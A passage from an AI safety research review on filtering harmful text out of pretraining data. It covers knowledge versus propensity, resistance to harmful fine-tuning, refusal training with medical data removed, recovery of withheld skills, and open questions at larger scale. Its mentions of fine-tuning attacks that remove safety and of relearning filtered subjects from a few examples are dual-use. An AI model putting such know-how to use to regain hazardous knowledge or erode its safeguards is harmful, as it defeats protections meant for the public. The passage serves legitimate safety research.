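### Does the difference between knowledge and propensity explain the results?

O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for knowledge because precise facts come from a few documents. A propensity such as rudeness needs no precise information, so a model can learn it from almost any text. On this view, the idea that models need to train on bad text to behave well applies only to propensities.

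Filtering harmful text out of the corpus does change how a model tends to behave. It reduced toxic output in experiments by Longpre and colleagues and misaligned answers in those by Tice and colleagues. But it has not reliably produced good behaviour that lasts. When O'Brien and colleagues tested the models from *Safety Pretraining*, the filtered ones did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

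The comparison is also confounded because the toxicity and biology studies used different filters, attacks and model sizes (1 to 1.7 billion parameters for toxicity, 6.9 billion for biology). None of these teams removed both toxic text and a technical subject from one corpus and ran the same tests on the resulting models.

Rathi and Radford offer a more specific explanation. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more of the others. It could do this by detecting unfamiliar words, without understanding medicine. Toxic text gives no such signal, because most of its words also appear in harmless text. Consistent with this explanation, the filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text but were poor at distinguishing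 neurology from infectious disease. However, the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones, so removing knowledge does not always make refusals easier to teach.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) gives evidence against the claim that knowledge comes only from a few documents. Marosi and Antal withheld individual skills during training. One chess model never trained on replies to check, although they still appeared in its input. It put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, but its top-ranked legal reply matched the human player's move in 64 percent of positions, compared with 68 percent for a fully trained model and 30 percent for chance. It had learned most of what it needed from the rest of the corpus. When they restored the withheld training signal, the model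 learned to respond to check from a small fraction of the data it would have needed from scratch. A model with 7 billion parameters regained a programming language in the same way.

So the division is probably one of degree. Filtering works to the extent that a model cannot learn the same thing from the remaining text. An isolated fact is hard to reconstruct from other documents, a programming language is easier because it resembles other languages, and rudeness is easier still. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a slightly different distinction, between broad fields of knowledge, where filtering seems more effective, and narrower behaviours. The existing experiments are consistent with both accounts.

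### What is unknown for larger models

No public experiment has tested these filters by pretraining a model with more than about 7 billion parameters from scratch. The charter experiments used models with up to 110 billion parameters, but those models had already finished pretraining on ordinary text.

So far, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models has widened as models improve, but Marosi and Antal found that the missing skill also becomes easier to regain. Rathi and Radford suspect that a large enough model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip through a filter, or from a few more in its prompt. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects. *DETER* (2026), which tested a related method on models with up to about 1 billion parameters, did the same, so neither result shows what happens with truly hazardous subjects.

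Such experiments are slow and expensive, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours of processor time on high-end chips, and the team could not afford to repeat the runs with different random seeds.

Developers of large models filter out harmful text anyway. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from its corpus and plans more specific filters for individual harms. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering out harmful text but gave no precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result.
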